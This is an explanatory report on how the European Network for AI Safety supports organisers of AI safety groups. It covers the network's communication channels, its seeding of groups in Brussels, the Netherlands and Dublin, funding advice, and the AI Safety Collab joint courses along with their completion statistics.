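# How the European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS) supports people who run AI safety groups

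## What ENAIS is and how it keeps organisers in touch

The European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS, pronounced "e-nice") is a small non-profit network that connects AI safety researchers and organisers of AI safety groups in Europe. Volunteers launched it in March 2023. AI safety here means work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. ENAIS focuses on field-building, which means it tries to bring people, skills and organisations into the field, and it leaves the research to others. It has offered organisers a Slack workspace, a monthly call, a newsletter, a directory, advice, help with starting new groups, and courses that many groups run together under the name AI Safety Collab. Most of the public evidence about this help comes from ENAIS's own posts, and for several of the offers there is no dated public evidence after 2025.

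An organiser is anyone, paid or volunteer, who runs a local, national or university AI safety group. University groups consist of students at one university, while city and national groups often include working professionals. *Communities*, a list AISafety.com updated on 30 March 2026, includes at least twenty of these groups in Europe. AI Safety Hungary offers courses, events, hackathons and one-to-one mentoring. The Frankfurt group holds open discussions every two weeks, the Danish one runs a regular online reading group, and students and researchers at ETH Zurich run courses, seminars and research projects. Running a national group can be a part-time or full-time job. When Gáspár, Landes and colleagues advertised for someone to found one in the Netherlands, they expected the founder to spend 20 to 40 hours a week building up technical and policy talent, giving career advice, running courses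 and connecting members with the wider community.

### The launch in 2023

The founders of ENAIS thought that people working on AI safety in Europe had too little contact with one another. Kran (2023), in *Announcing the European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS)*, wrote of a "lack of interaction among various groups in the region" and called the continent's AI safety communities isolated. He offered no survey or count to support this, so it is the judgement of researchers and field-builders working in those communities. He attributed the problem to the decentralisation of AI safety work in Europe. Researchers and groups were spread across many cities and several countries, with no common place to find out who was active elsewhere.

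Kran gave three reasons for making the organisation European rather than worldwide. It could deal better with local matters such as the EU AI Act, its members would find it easier to work together, and free travel within the Schengen area makes joint events simpler to arrange.

His post appeared on 22 March 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Many AI safety groups and funders grew out of that movement. He promised five things:

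- a website where people could find Europe's AI safety hubs and resources for field-building, with a map on the front page;
- a quarterly newsletter on what field-builders and researchers in continental Europe ought to know;
- a professional network, and a database of the organisations and people working on AI safety;
- events, and one-to-one career advice for people moving into AI safety or changing roles within it;
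- support for people who wanted to create a similar organisation in another region.

Only the first three of the five promises are about keeping people in touch. The fifth concerned regions beyond Europe, and Latin America does have a network with a similar name, LANAIS. Kran also had less firm plans to support coworking spaces, to help independent researchers find funding or an employer of record (a company that formally employs someone on behalf of another organisation), and perhaps, in the longer run, to regrant, which means passing donors' money on in smaller grants. Members could also hold their own events under the ENAIS name.

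At first ENAIS had no staff, and a "coordination board" of temporary volunteers across Europe ran the network. ENAIS thanked nine people for their part in it, including Gergő Gáspár, who later became its director. The volunteers expected to hand over to one or more people in permanent posts once they had funding, but warned anyone thinking of applying not to quit their job yet. They held an hour-long launch event on 5 April 2023, with short talks from communities in various countries and time to socialise afterwards.

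### Slack and the monthly call

Slack is a chat service, common in workplaces, that sorts conversation into channels by subject. ENAIS keeps a workspace there, and one of its channels, #fieldbuilders-newsletter, shows fairly well how such a thing ties in with the rest. Until February 2025, a person subscribing to the ENAIS newsletter could ask for a reminder at the start of each month to send in items. Gergő (2025), in *AIS Berlin, events, opportunities and the flipped gameboard*, moved that option to the Slack channel, so that an organiser with an event to announce or a job to fill could post it there for the next issue. (Gergő is Gáspár, who signs the newsletter with his first name and posts on the forum as "gergo".)

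ENAIS seems to have only Slack. *Communities* gives its platforms as "Local, Slack", but lists dozens of other AI safety groups with a server on Discord, a similar service. It also rates ENAIS "active", the second-highest of four levels, but that rating covers the whole network and doesn't show how many organisers read the Slack or how quickly a question there gets an answer. The ENAIS Slack does have the advantage of little competition. The same page marks as inactive the Alignment Ecosystem Slack, an invitation-only Slack for people working on field-building projects.

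Organisers who would rather talk can join a monthly call. In late 2024, ENAIS announced coordination calls for European field-builders, usually on the last Tuesday of the month. It gave dates for 26 November, 28 January and 25 February, but had not yet settled the December date. Each call ran on Zoom from 17:45 to 18:10 Central European Time. Organisers did not have to apply, and they could subscribe to a calendar of the dates. By February 2025, ENAIS was running the calls with AI Safety Collab, and organisers could read a draft agenda beforehand.

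If ten organisers join a 25-minute call, each has two and a half minutes. That is enough to say what their group is doing and learn whom to write to afterwards, but hardly enough to work through a difficult problem such as a collapsing committee or a refused grant. The short format does have the advantage of taking up little of a volunteer's time. Neither announcement of the calls includes how many people came or what they gained, so it is hard to say more about how useful the calls are.

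### The Fieldbuilders Newsletter

The newsletter is the best documented channel because Gáspár reposted issues on public forums. ENAIS had started the newsletter by late 2024, when it announced the calls. Gáspár moved it to Substack with the sixth issue, in February 2025, and renamed it the *Fieldbuilders Newsletter* because that title described its scope more briefly.

That issue began with the notice of the move, followed by an invitation to the call on 25 February. The invitation mistakenly gave the time in summer time, which could have put a reader who took it literally an hour out. The issue then listed ten conferences and retreats between March and October, most with an application deadline. Nine were in Europe and one was in Mexico City. They included a retreat for community builders in Germany that was open to AI safety organisers, a summer school near London on cooperative AI, and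 a United Nations summit in Geneva.

Seven of the ten were effective altruism (EA) events. People who care about AI safety but not about EA often assume these conferences are not for them, so Gáspár advised organisers to tell their members that nobody has to be interested in EA to attend, that much of the content is about AI safety, and that many people, himself included, go only to meet others in the field. He had seen several cases of people who did not know this. For a newcomer running a group outside the EA movement, this advice was probably more useful than the list of events, which anybody could have compiled from the conference websites.

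A section of openings for organisers and their members followed:

- a fellowship in AI journalism from Tarbell, closing on 28 February;
- an intensive course from BlueDot Impact, a provider of AI safety courses, starting afresh every week from 17 February to 24 March;
- a junior research fellowship with the ILINA Program in Africa, closing on 15 March;
- a leadership role at the Cambridge AI safety hub, closing on 21 February;
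- the post of chief executive at LISA, a London centre for AI safety research, closing on 24 February.

Gáspár referred readers who wanted more frequent updates to a weekly bulletin of events and training and to a board of EA jobs. He then asked people who might start a city or national organisation to get in touch. He also recommended *The Gameboard has Been Flipped*, a much-discussed forum post on how the outlook for AI had changed, because its argument, if right, would affect field-building and communications projects too.

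The issue's last news item was a message from AI Safety Berlin, which had just launched. Its founders had no funding and were working in a personal capacity. They wanted feedback on their website and events, as well as supporters and co-organisers, and said they were open to funding but not actively looking for it yet. Their case shows that organisers could still be isolated two years after ENAIS began, even in a capital city. The newsletter could introduce them to people who had already set up a group, which a list of deadlines could not do. There is no record of whether anyone wrote to Berlin as a result.

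In the eighth issue, published two months later on 23 April 2025, Gáspár explained that he now numbered the issues instead of labelling them by month (gergo (2025), in *Funding and job opportunities, events, and thoughts on professionals (Fieldbuilders newsletter #8)*). He often failed to finish before the month ended and did not want the date in the subject line to matter too much. Readers could still expect about one issue a month, well above the quarterly rate that Kran had promised. The April issue led with funding notices and had a longer reading list of thirteen items. Several were directly useful to groups, including a piece on how to streamline academic reading groups and a LinkedIn post about the scenario *AI 2027*, which the post's author had given organisers permission to reuse.

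Both issues read as if one well-connected person wrote them to pass on what he comes across. This makes them quick to read and occasionally opinionated, but it also makes the newsletter dependent on his time.

### The directory, the map and the email template

Both issues ended with the same block of links, including one to the ENAIS directory, where individuals sign up, and one to a map, where organisers add their group. The idea dates from the launch. In 2023, people joined the network by filling in a form with their interests, their location and how open they were to collaboration, and they could choose to be visible only to other members. The volunteers hoped that members would use the database to find collaborators, co-workers in the same city and co-founders, and that the network would learn which organisations were working across Europe. The map at that time marked groups in green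 and individual researchers or smaller groups in blue, and anyone could add to it.

The directory is useful only if people add themselves to it, and they have to be persuaded to do so. One of the first comments under the launch post came from a supporter who had lost about ten minutes of typing because the form did not save on a mobile phone. By 2025 Gáspár was asking organisers to help recruit people, and he supplied a ready-made email inviting their members to sign up. Sending it took an organiser a minute or two, and people in other cities could then find each member who responded. The organiser benefits less directly, when a member moves to Vienna and finds a group there, or when a visiting researcher looks for somewhere to give a talk. ENAIS's posts about the directory give neither the number of entries nor an example of two people who met through it.

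Two other links went to a map of AI safety organisations on AISafety.com and a resource centre for groups, both maintained by other people. The February issue also gave Gáspár's own address for anyone who wanted career advice or tips on running a group.

### The change of director, and the channels in 2026

By then Gáspár was handling much of ENAIS's contact with organisers. He wrote the newsletter and answered requests for advice, and he knew the work at university, national and European level. EA UK, which supports the effective altruism community across the United Kingdom, described his background when it announced his appointment as its director. It said he had begun in 2019 with a university group in Budapest that grew into the national group EA Hungary, had founded AI Safety Hungary in 2022, and had then spent about two years as a part-time director of ENAIS.

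ENAIS started looking for a replacement on 3 October 2025. The job advert, *ENAIS is looking for an Executive Director (apply by 20th October)* (gergo and ENAIS, 2025), offered 20 to 25 hours of work a week at 25 to 40 euros an hour, or roughly 13,000 to 26,000 euros over a six-month contract. The contract was renewable if performance and funding allowed. The director would work remotely from anywhere in Europe, report to the board in a monthly call, and need its approval for major new programmes and significant expenses.

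Gáspár stayed on as a member of that board. The other members were Esben Kran, who had written the launch post and was now co-director of Apart Research, known for its research hackathons; Dušan Nešić, founder of the AI safety hub in Serbia; Jonathan Claybrough, a board member of the French organisation EffiSciences; and Teun van der Weij of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Dennis Howell was head of operations and Kambar Orazbekov led on policy. Lili Csabai and a volunteer, Evander Hammer, helped run AI Safety Collab.

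The advert is also a fair guide to what ENAIS by then saw as its main work. It calls AI Safety Collab the flagship and mentions the groups that ENAIS had helped to start, but it does not mention the newsletter, the coordination calls or the directory, either as achievements or as duties of the new director.

It is unclear whether the board appointed a director. ENAIS wanted someone to start in November or early December 2025, but no dated announcement of an appointment has been found, and later posts came from the existing team. Howell and Csabai signed the December call for local organisers, *AI Safety Collab 2026 Winter* (ENAIS, Lili and Dennis, 2025). In June 2026 they and Orazbekov presented a new course on how to make the long-term future go well (Lili, Kambar and Dennis, 2026, *AIS Collab is Piloting an AGI Preparedness Course*). When applications for the course opened on 29 July, *Applications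 Open* (ENAIS, 2026) gave Howell's address for questions and named no director.

So the organisation was active in the summer of 2026. The record for the individual channels is patchier:

| Channel | Latest dated trace |
|---|---|
| Slack workspace | 30 March 2026, in *Communities* |
| Monthly coordination call | Invitation to the call of 25 February 2025, from Gergő |
| *Fieldbuilders Newsletter* | Number 8, on 23 April 2025, from gergo |
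| Directory, group map and email template | Links in the same issue, 23 April 2025 |

There is reasonably good evidence that ENAIS uses Slack. The December 2025 post promised Slack support to groups joining the winter course, and the June 2026 post promised a shared channel to each small group of participants. Neither is necessarily in the workspace that organisers use among themselves.

The lack of public mentions of the other three is weak evidence that they stopped. Calendar subscribers needed no public notice of a call, which may be why the April 2025 newsletter did not mention one. New issues of the newsletter could have gone out on Substack without being copied to the forum, and a directory can stay online for years without anyone writing about it. ENAIS's forum account is also an incomplete record. In spring 2026, its ten most recent posts included the February 2025 newsletter but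 not the April one, which Gáspár had posted under his own name. Still, Gáspár wrote the newsletter, and no later issue under another name has surfaced. An organiser who wants to join a call or be listed in the directory would do best to ask Howell first.

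## Help with starting city and national groups

As well as connecting existing organisers, ENAIS tried to find founders for new groups and help them start. Field-builders call this seeding. ENAIS advertised for founders in places including Brussels, Paris and the Netherlands, and in early 2025 it offered help to anyone who wanted to start a city or national group, wherever they lived.

### The offer to founders

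Possible founders filled in a short expression-of-interest form before any formal application. ENAIS introduced it in a forum post, *Start an AIS safety field-building organization at the city or national level*. The form was also open to people who already ran such a group and wanted more hands-on help, and to people who were unsure whether starting one was the right career move. Gáspár offered to talk the decision through with those who were unsure.

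Depending on how well a person suited the work, ENAIS would help with:

- fundraising;
- the organisation's strategy and structure;
- mentoring and professional development;
- networking;
- promoting the group, and finding people in the area who already had an interest in AI safety;
- career advice for the group's members;
- newsletters and similar writing.

Several of these kinds of help are closer to work than to advice. Someone who helps write a newsletter or find the first twenty members saves a founder days of work, and a network as small as ENAIS could do that for only a few groups at a time. Gáspár therefore gave priority for hands-on support to people who worked at least 20 hours a week on field-building or would consider doing so eventually. Other organisers of city and national groups could have an advice call. He referred university groups to Kairos, which specialises in them,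 though he was happy to have a quick call with their organisers too. *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders* (Chin and Rodskog, 2026) has since announced a seeding scheme for student groups in partnership with Kairos.

ENAIS was more likely to give hands-on help to mid-career and senior professionals, even if they could not, or did not plan to, make field-building their job. Gáspár thought that AI safety was short of experienced people and that a founder with a long career would attract others like themselves. This is plausible, but he gave no figures to support it. The 20-hour threshold mattered more for younger volunteers. The unpaid founders of AI Safety Berlin, for example, would have been offered only a call unless they said they might turn professional later.

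There is little public record of the calls, but Gáspár's blog gives a fair idea of what he talked about. When he introduced the blog, he wrote that he had explained the same points about funding, retreats and "heavy-tailed impact" (the idea that a few people or projects account for most of the results) to new organisers many times, and wanted somewhere to refer them. He also wanted to write down the franker opinions that field-builders share at conferences but rarely publish.

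He has kept writing the blog since stepping down as ENAIS's director. The list of posts by gergo includes pieces on why every organisation needs a privacy policy (September 2025), the case against most community retreats (December 2025) and when to invest in people (August 2026). The newest post is dated 15 September 2026. It is unclear who at ENAIS, if anyone, took over the advice calls.

### Brussels

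The EU makes its AI policy in Brussels, and several think tanks there work on AI safety. In *Help us seed AI Safety Brussels* (2024), Gergő Gáspár argued for starting a group in the city because it had no established one with paid staff to bring together people doing this work or to reach students and professionals. To his knowledge, it had no university groups either.

Gáspár's partners were two local people from the EA community. Tom Dugnoille, a software engineer, helped organise EA Brussels and had lived in the city for nine years. Armand Bosquillon de Jenlis, a computer engineer and independent researcher on AI policy, had lived in Belgium for 31 years. They would explain the local context to a founder, and Gáspár would share what he had learned from running courses and events in Hungary.

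The three left the final strategy to whoever took the job, but Gáspár's first suggestion was courses for professionals. He estimated that a funded person or team could introduce hundreds of them a year to AI safety and help some find jobs in the field. The senior people already in Brussels were too busy with their own policy work to teach newcomers. A founder could also start student groups and hold events, including invitation-only dinners like those an organiser in Washington had found valuable. Gáspár was less sure about the events and was still asking contacts in Brussels whether they lacked chances to meet.

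A former participant in the EU Tech Policy Fellowship, an eight-week training programme, said it accepted 12 of about 300 applicants. That suggests much unmet demand for training in AI policy, although the applicants may not all have lived in Brussels and a part-time local course differs from a selective fellowship.

Gáspár also warned that the plan could do harm. He wrote that any new field-building organisation carries some risk, and that the risks in Brussels were "significantly higher" than for other city or national groups because of the city's importance to AI policy. He did not say what the harm would be. The most likely harm is to reputation. Officials who first hear about AI safety from a clumsy or ill-informed group may be slower to listen to the next person who raises it, and much of that harm would fall on the think tanks already working in Brussels.

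To limit the risk, he sought advice from experienced community builders and from people working on AI policy in the city. He asked for volunteers to look for ways the strategy could go wrong, and invited anyone who thought the group would do more harm than good to write to him, anonymously if they preferred. He also decided that the group would not request meetings with staff at the European Parliament and similar bodies, because the think tanks were better placed to do that. This is probably the most useful of the safeguards, since it would have kept an inexperienced team away from the people it could most easily put off. The others depended on critics coming forward and on the founders being willing to drop the plan if the critics were right.

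ENAIS wanted an executive director for 20 to 40 hours a week who understood AI safety and EU policy, had a strong network in AI policy or a related field, and could manage a budget and staff. The first meetups and courses were to begin in early 2025. ENAIS aimed to pay 80,000 to 120,000 euros a year before tax (about 42,000 to 62,000 after tax) but had not yet secured the money. People with these qualifications usually have a good job already, and an uncertain salary gives them little reason to leave it.

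There is no sign that anyone founded the organisation. In October 2025, gergo and ENAIS gave Dublin and the Netherlands, but not Brussels, as examples of places where the network had helped start groups.

BlueDot Impact, a course provider, has run some of the planned events anyway. It held its first community gathering in the city, advertised as *AI Safety Meet-Up Brussels*, in the upstairs room of a café. On 10 December 2025 it brought in three speakers to discuss whether EU rules could shape AI safety worldwide, and its *Brussels AI Safety Meetup* page lists 62 attendees. A second talk at the same venue, on 23 February 2026, had 47 sign-ups at one point beforehand. Neither of these two event pages mentions ENAIS. Meetups every couple of months give people a chance to meet, which was the need Gáspár had been least sure of, but they don't replace the courses or the career advice.

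### The Netherlands

In the Netherlands, ENAIS could build on existing local groups in Amsterdam, Delft, Eindhoven, Tilburg, Groningen, Utrecht, Nijmegen, Maastricht and Rotterdam, as well as several research and advocacy organisations. *Dutch AI Safety Coordination Forum* describes an earlier experiment in coordination, in which participants from at least five university groups met representatives of ENAIS, the Existential Risk Observatory and PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI. The university groups had been running their introductory courses separately, and the participants wanted to understand one another's work and find ways to combine it.

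ENAIS advertised for a paid national director in early 2025. Six people signed the advertisement, *AIS Netherlands is looking for a Founding Executive Director (EOI form)*, alongside Gáspár. They included Joshua Landes of BlueDot Impact, James Herbert of EA Netherlands, Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, and the founders of the groups in Eindhoven, Tilburg and Rotterdam. A new director would therefore have had the backing of several of the people they were supposed to coordinate. This mattered because the country's nine local groups might otherwise have questioned the need for another organisation.

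Much of the job resembled the one in Brussels, and both adverts mentioned retreats and policy fellowships. But this job included supporting the local groups, and its salary was lower, at 45,000 to 78,000 euros before tax for full-time work, again not yet secured. ENAIS said it would measure success by counting the people who entered research fellowships, founded projects or moved into AI safety careers, along with new connections and policy fellows. It encouraged people who lacked some of the qualifications to apply, and promised to help them learn on the job.

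A national organisation followed, the Dutch Network for AI Safety (DNAIS), with Dennis Howell of ENAIS as one of its co-founders. DNAIS launched at BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Meet-up Amsterdam*, an evening event with BlueDot and EA Netherlands as co-hosts. In 2025, while registration was open, 37 people had signed up. In spring 2026 AISafety.com still listed DNAIS on its *In-person AI safety communities* page and described it as building a national community "in collaboration with ENAIS" through meetups and referrals to learning opportunities.

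ENAIS got a Dutch organisation, DNAIS, though perhaps not the one it had advertised. No public account has surfaced of a hiring round, a salaried director or any results on the measures it had chosen. The Netherlands has another national body, Safe AI Netherlands. Müller, its director, calls it "the national AI safety organization". It grew out of the Groningen group and now has chapters in Groningen, Utrecht and Amsterdam. It has taught more than 100 students in at least nine rounds of its course, and it supports research. Müller lists DNAIS among its collaborators, so the two seem to be on good terms. Still, a newcomer in Utrecht could reasonably be unsure which to join, and Safe AI Netherlands was doing much of the teaching that ENAIS wanted from the founder of a Dutch organisation.

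### Dublin

AI Safety Dublin existed before the founders' form. The group says it ran a course on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend) in March 2024, one on AI policy in July and a second on alignment in August. No ENAIS advert for a Dublin founder has been found, so no stated reason for choosing the city has been found either. The simplest explanation is that a suitable founder already lived there.

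She was Ojasvi Gupta, who runs a consultancy that assesses AI models for fairness and accuracy and has worked in AI strategy for more than seven years, including at Accenture. The team page of AI Safety Dublin also lists a data scientist with over a decade of experience and a recent PhD graduate who studied the inner workings of machine-learning models used in healthcare. The fourth member is Gáspár, listed as co-director of ENAIS. He was therefore part of the group and not only an outside adviser, but the group does not describe what he did.

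Gupta's team fits his later argument about professionals fairly well, since it gave talks to groups where experienced people already met, such as a network for women in cybersecurity, the programmers' group PyData and a group at the software company Workday. The Dublin group says its community has more than 200 people. Anyone can join by filling in a form, so that figure probably reflects the size of the mailing list more than attendance. ENAIS was still citing Dublin as a success in October 2025, but the last dated event on the group's site is a meetup that January, and it is unclear how active the group has been since.

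In Dublin and the Netherlands, ENAIS worked with people who were already running something or were close to ENAIS itself. In Brussels, it had willing local helpers but needed to recruit a highly qualified leader, and apparently never did. Three cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that this kind of support is likely to help someone who already has a team and a first course planned more than a city with a good case for a group but nobody to lead it.

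### Help with finding money

ENAIS could not itself pay the founders it was looking for. In its adverts for Brussels and the Netherlands, and in a parallel one for Paris, *Executive Director for AIS France Expression of Interest*, it said it was talking to funders about seeding city and national groups across the world. It also used the forms to find out how many local people might take such a job. For Brussels and the Netherlands, it planned either to hold an open hiring round or to help the strongest candidates apply for grants themselves. Applying for grants shifts much of the risk to candidates, who may spend weeks on an application and get neither a grant nor a job. ENAIS was open about this, and told people to fill in the form now instead of waiting for a job announcement. It is not publicly known whether the talks produced any money.

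Organisers outside these schemes got leads through the newsletter. In the issue of 23 April 2025, Gergő listed four sources:

| Funder | What he told organisers |
|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | The deadline was 2 May, but early applicants had an advantage because of the fund's system of Speculation Grants |
| Long-Term Future Fund | It had just finished a round of grants |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | People whom the Long-Term Future Fund had turned down could still apply here |
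| Manifund | It had announced its regranting programme for 2025, with 2.25 million dollars available |

In the note on the EA Infrastructure Fund, Gáspár told organisers to apply separately even if they had allowed the Long-Term Future Fund to forward their application. Without that advice, an organiser might have waited for an answer to an application that nobody was considering. The first deadline on the list was only nine days away, which suited people who had a proposal ready but gave beginners very little time to plan a group, draw up a budget and find referees.

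At the launch, Kran raised the possibility of regranting, which would have made ENAIS a funder as well. There is no public sign that ENAIS ever made a grant to a group, and its finances make this unlikely. In a comment on its call for the winter 2026 courses, ENAIS said it could not pay even the discussion leaders because of "funding constraints".

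## AI Safety Collab: courses run jointly for many groups

Almost every university AI safety group runs an introductory course, and much of the work is administrative, such as processing applications, finding an hour when eight people are free, and replacing a discussion leader who falls ill. Through AI Safety Collab (AIS Collab), ENAIS does most of this work centrally for many groups.

### Who does what

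Organisers begin a round by filling in a form. In the spring 2025 round, this took about three minutes, and whoever filled it in became their group's representative. AI Safety Collab invited all the representatives to a call to explain what taking part would involve and answer questions. Each organiser then copied a template of the application form, shared it locally, made publicity from other templates and stayed reachable on Slack.

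Organisers also looked for facilitators to lead weekly discussion groups of five to ten participants. Ideally, each local group supplied enough facilitators for its own participants, but the programme pools facilitators, so a local group with fifteen participants and one willing facilitator could still join. After the course, organisers spoke one-to-one with the most engaged participants. A central team could hardly do this, because local organisers are the ones who know which reading group or committee post might suit a promising newcomer.

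The centre did the rest, supplying the curriculum, training the facilitators, scheduling the groups and maintaining the online infrastructure. In the call for the winter 2026 round, ENAIS and colleagues told organisers they did not need to manage applications either.

Some of the groups that joined were not European. AI Safety Atlas' *AI Safety Courses* lists AI Safety Hungary, Safe AI London, EA Norway, the Russian-speaking group Paperclip Minimizers and the worldwide AI Safety Global Society among those that ran courses as part of AI Safety Collab.

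### From twelve weeks to five

The programme became shorter and more uniform within a year. In January 2025, Evander H., gergo and ENAIS used *AI Safety Collab 2025* to ask groups what they wanted and to propose three possible curricula. ENAIS's call for the August round, *AI Safety Collab 2025 Summer*, offered two, and the winter round had one.

| | Summer 2025 | Winter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 4 August to 27 October | 26 January to 1 March |
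| Length | 8 weeks, plus an optional 4-week project | Orientation week, plus 4 weeks of discussion |
| Material | AI Safety Atlas (technical) or BlueDot (governance) | AI Safety Atlas only |
| Publicity | Templates, with optional help from Amplify | Templates |
| Facilitators from the group | Optional | Organisers find or invite possible ones; no pay |
| Organiser's hours | Not stated | 2–10 a week before the 14 January deadline, then 0–3 a week |

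The AI Safety Atlas is an open textbook. Amplify, a marketing organisation that Gáspár helped to found, would set up a group's online advertising campaign for free, but the group was expected to pay for the advertisements. In spring 2025 Amplify could sometimes advance that money or even pay it, but the summer call no longer mentioned this, and the winter call did not mention Amplify.

Organisers' total hours in the winter could vary widely. Someone who signed up on 19 December, the day the call appeared, and worked the maximum would have spent about 37 hours on publicity and another 15 during the course. Someone who signed up on the last day, 28 December, and did the minimum would have spent about five hours altogether. Either way, the outreach fell over Christmas and New Year, when students are away and few people read a group's announcements.

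ENAIS did not explain why it shortened the course. In two earlier rounds, attendance had dropped to about 40% by the later weeks, which would have been a good reason. Lack of money may have been another. The programme had always been cheap. Gáspár said the rounds up to early 2025 cost one premium Zoom account for about 400 participants. The facilitators of winter 2026 were unpaid, but the January 2025 plan had also asked for volunteers.

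*AI Safety Collab Winter 2026*, one listing of the winter round on the effective altruism website, names Lightspeed Grants as a backer and describes the funding as reliable. An AI wrote the text, and its account of the funding is hard to reconcile with ENAIS's lack of money for facilitators. The grant may well exist, but the listing is poor evidence for its size or reliability.

### How many people finish

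The most detailed results come from AIS Collab Germany, the forerunner of the joint programme. It reported on its winter 2023 and summer 2024 rounds, and later added early figures for the much larger international round of spring 2025. The percentages below are calculated from its counts.

| | Winter 2023 | Summer 2024 | Spring 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 118 | 83 | 372 |
| Active participants | 63 | 60 | 236 |
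| Meaning of "active" | Attended at least one session | Attended at least one session | Placed in a group |
| Finished | 30 | 38 | Not published |
| Finished, as share of applicants | 25% | 46% | – |
| Finished, as share of active participants | 48% | 63% | – |

In winter 2023, 55 of the 118 applicants never attended a session, the largest drop-off in that round. In summer 2024, a larger share of applicants came at least once, and a larger share of those finished. With two small rounds, it is hard to know whether the organisers had improved the course or attracted more committed people.

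Participants could evidently miss the last session and still count as having finished. In winter 2023, attendance fell from about 90% at the start to about 40% by the eighth week, which is some 25 people, fewer than the 30 who finished. Fewer than five participants did a project in the first round, and two did in the second. AI Safety Atlas lists attendance at 80% of sessions and a final project, or something equivalent, as common requirements for a certificate. The German standard was probably lower, and the organisers recommended stricter requirements, compulsory exercises and compulsory projects.

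Participants' opinions of the course are much less certain. About 18 of the 63 active participants answered the survey in the first round and about 8 of the 60 in the second. Of those who answered, roughly half in winter and a quarter in summer said they would not otherwise have engaged with AI safety. In both rounds about a quarter planned to explore a career in the field, which in the second round means about two people. People who enjoyed a course are also more likely to answer a survey about it, so these shares may be too high for the whole group. AIS Collab Germany called the results indicative and recommended a follow-up survey after three months, but no results from one have surfaced.

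The spring 2025 round drew 372 applicants, more than four times as many as summer 2024, with little outreach beyond the established local groups. The team accepted 312 and placed 236 in discussion groups. They lived in more than 30 countries, with the largest numbers in London (32), Paris (15), Berlin (12), Moscow (10) and Bengaluru (9). AIS Collab Germany reported that the share of accepted people who became active rose from 73% to 76%, but the two figures measure different things. The first counts people who came to a session, and the second counts people with a place in a group, some of whom may never have come. Attendance and completion figures had not yet been filled in.

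### The advertised figures

Organisers deciding whether to join would have seen simpler figures. From January 2025 until the summer call, the programme advertised a completion rate of 63% and satisfaction of 8.9 out of 10. In December 2025 it advertised 54% completion and 9.5 satisfaction. It did not say which participants any of these figures covered.

The 63% completion rate matches the summer 2024 round, the better of the two German rounds, in which 38 of 60 active participants finished. Across both rounds, 55% of active participants finished, or 34% of applicants. The German record suggests that 20 applications would lead to about seven graduates, but an organiser who applied the 63% rate to applications might expect 12 or 13.

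The satisfaction score of 8.9 is harder to trace. In the German report, that number appears only as the winter 2023 score for the feeling of community. The same participants rated their likelihood of recommending the course at about 7.8 on average, and the average in the next round was about 7. Both the 8.9 and the later 9.5 may come from other rounds whose data is unpublished. Neither came with a response rate. The lower completion rate given in December 2025 at least suggests that ENAIS updated its claims when they became less flattering.

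The totals have changed as well. In October 2025, when they advertised for a new director, gergo and ENAIS wrote that AI Safety Collab had "already reached thousands of participants". The programme's 2026 page, Better Futures Fellowship, lists 2,361 applicants and "1000+" participants over 11 rounds of courses, along with 173 trained facilitators and an average recommendation of 8.97 out of 10. In the job advert, gergo and ENAIS were most likely counting applicants. The newer figures are better to use because they count applicants and participants separately.

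Two other claims recur in the calls for organisers: that the courses led to several new local groups and that participants made strong career moves. Both are quite possible, but the calls don't name any of the groups or people, and the German survey covered only intentions.

### Does a central team save work?

While the 2025 programme was still being planned, Gáspár and a BlueDot staff member argued publicly about whether it could work. The argument was prompted by a post of 7 January 2025, *Your group needs all the help it can get (FBB #1)*, in which gergo (2025) compared running a group to running an early-stage education non-profit. He wrote that introductory courses took up most of an organiser's term and that many groups repeated mistakes others had already learned to avoid. He argued that if a more experienced team handled operations, organisers could spend the time on their own learning,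 their members and projects that no remote team can run, such as intensive bootcamps.

He also argued that a central team could keep a course going after the main organiser moves away. Often nobody takes over, in some cases because the remaining members cannot spare ten or more hours a week. With a central team, they would only need to lead one or two discussion groups, which they might still manage.

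Gáspár anticipated several objections. He suggested that organisers who wanted to learn project management could help with the joint effort and be mentored by experienced people. Universities whose terms began at different times could join different rounds in parallel. He preferred in-person sessions and was happy for groups to hold them, but said that rooms can be expensive and that six or more parallel groups are complicated to arrange. He also thought that groups' main difficulty was getting people to apply, and wanted a specialist team to help with advertising, though he acknowledged that he might be biased because he ran an organisation that did such work. The spring round drew 372 applicants with minimal outreach, which suggests that at least established groups could attract people without such a team.

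Adam Jones of BlueDot Impact, whose courses many groups copy, replied the next day. BlueDot had tried helping a few groups this way and found that a third party "can actually add more work than it saves", especially when the course is small. Gáspár asked him to say more, because this was the main question the programme depended on.

Jones gave two reasons. The first was that groups nearly always want something different from the standard course, such as their own facilitators, other readings, a translation or a room on campus. If they didn't, he argued, their members could simply take BlueDot's course. Each special arrangement has to be explained and managed, and each problem during the course, such as a sick facilitator or a cancelled room booking, involves one more party. The second reason was specific to BlueDot, which had built its software for its own courses and had to help groups use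 it by hand.

He thought most of the customisation was unnecessary, but said that groups treated it as essential. He recommended, with moderate confidence, building tools for scheduling, admissions and reading lists that organisers can use without help, plus templates for curricula, marketing and evaluation. He advised against outsourcing the more human side of operations. He also advised against writing long guides, because people don't read them.

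Gáspár agreed with nearly all of this, but not the central point. AIS Collab had already coordinated fairly uniform courses, and he expected most groups to give up some of their preferences in return for the help, especially groups that could not run a course alone. He thought groups that felt strongly about customisation should run their own version. He was still unsure whether participating groups should hold sessions in person.

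Chris Leong, who had organised courses for AI Safety Australia and New Zealand, agreed with Gáspár. He wrote that far more people will volunteer to lead a discussion than to handle logistics, and that he had found scheduling painful even though it took few hours. He expected national groups to gain the most, then city groups, and university groups the least. Students are mostly on campus already, so a university group loses more by moving a course online. This distinction is useful because Gáspár's case was largely about university groups.

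Many of the people a local group attracts would not have got into BlueDot's course, which Jones suggested members could take instead. In March 2025, BlueDot was accepting 28% of applicants to its alignment course and 47% to its governance course, while AI Safety Collab accepted 84% that spring. Those who did get into BlueDot would not necessarily have met anyone in their own city.

The published results only partly support Gáspár on the main question. Several groups accepted a standard course, and the central team placed 236 people in one round, so such a scheme can run at that size. But groups that insisted on their own readings would not have signed up, so it's unclear from those that took part how common they are. No public figures compare the hours an organiser spends inside the scheme with the hours needed to run the same course alone. The winter call's figure of 2 to 10 hours a week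 is what ENAIS expected, and no log of organisers' actual hours has surfaced.

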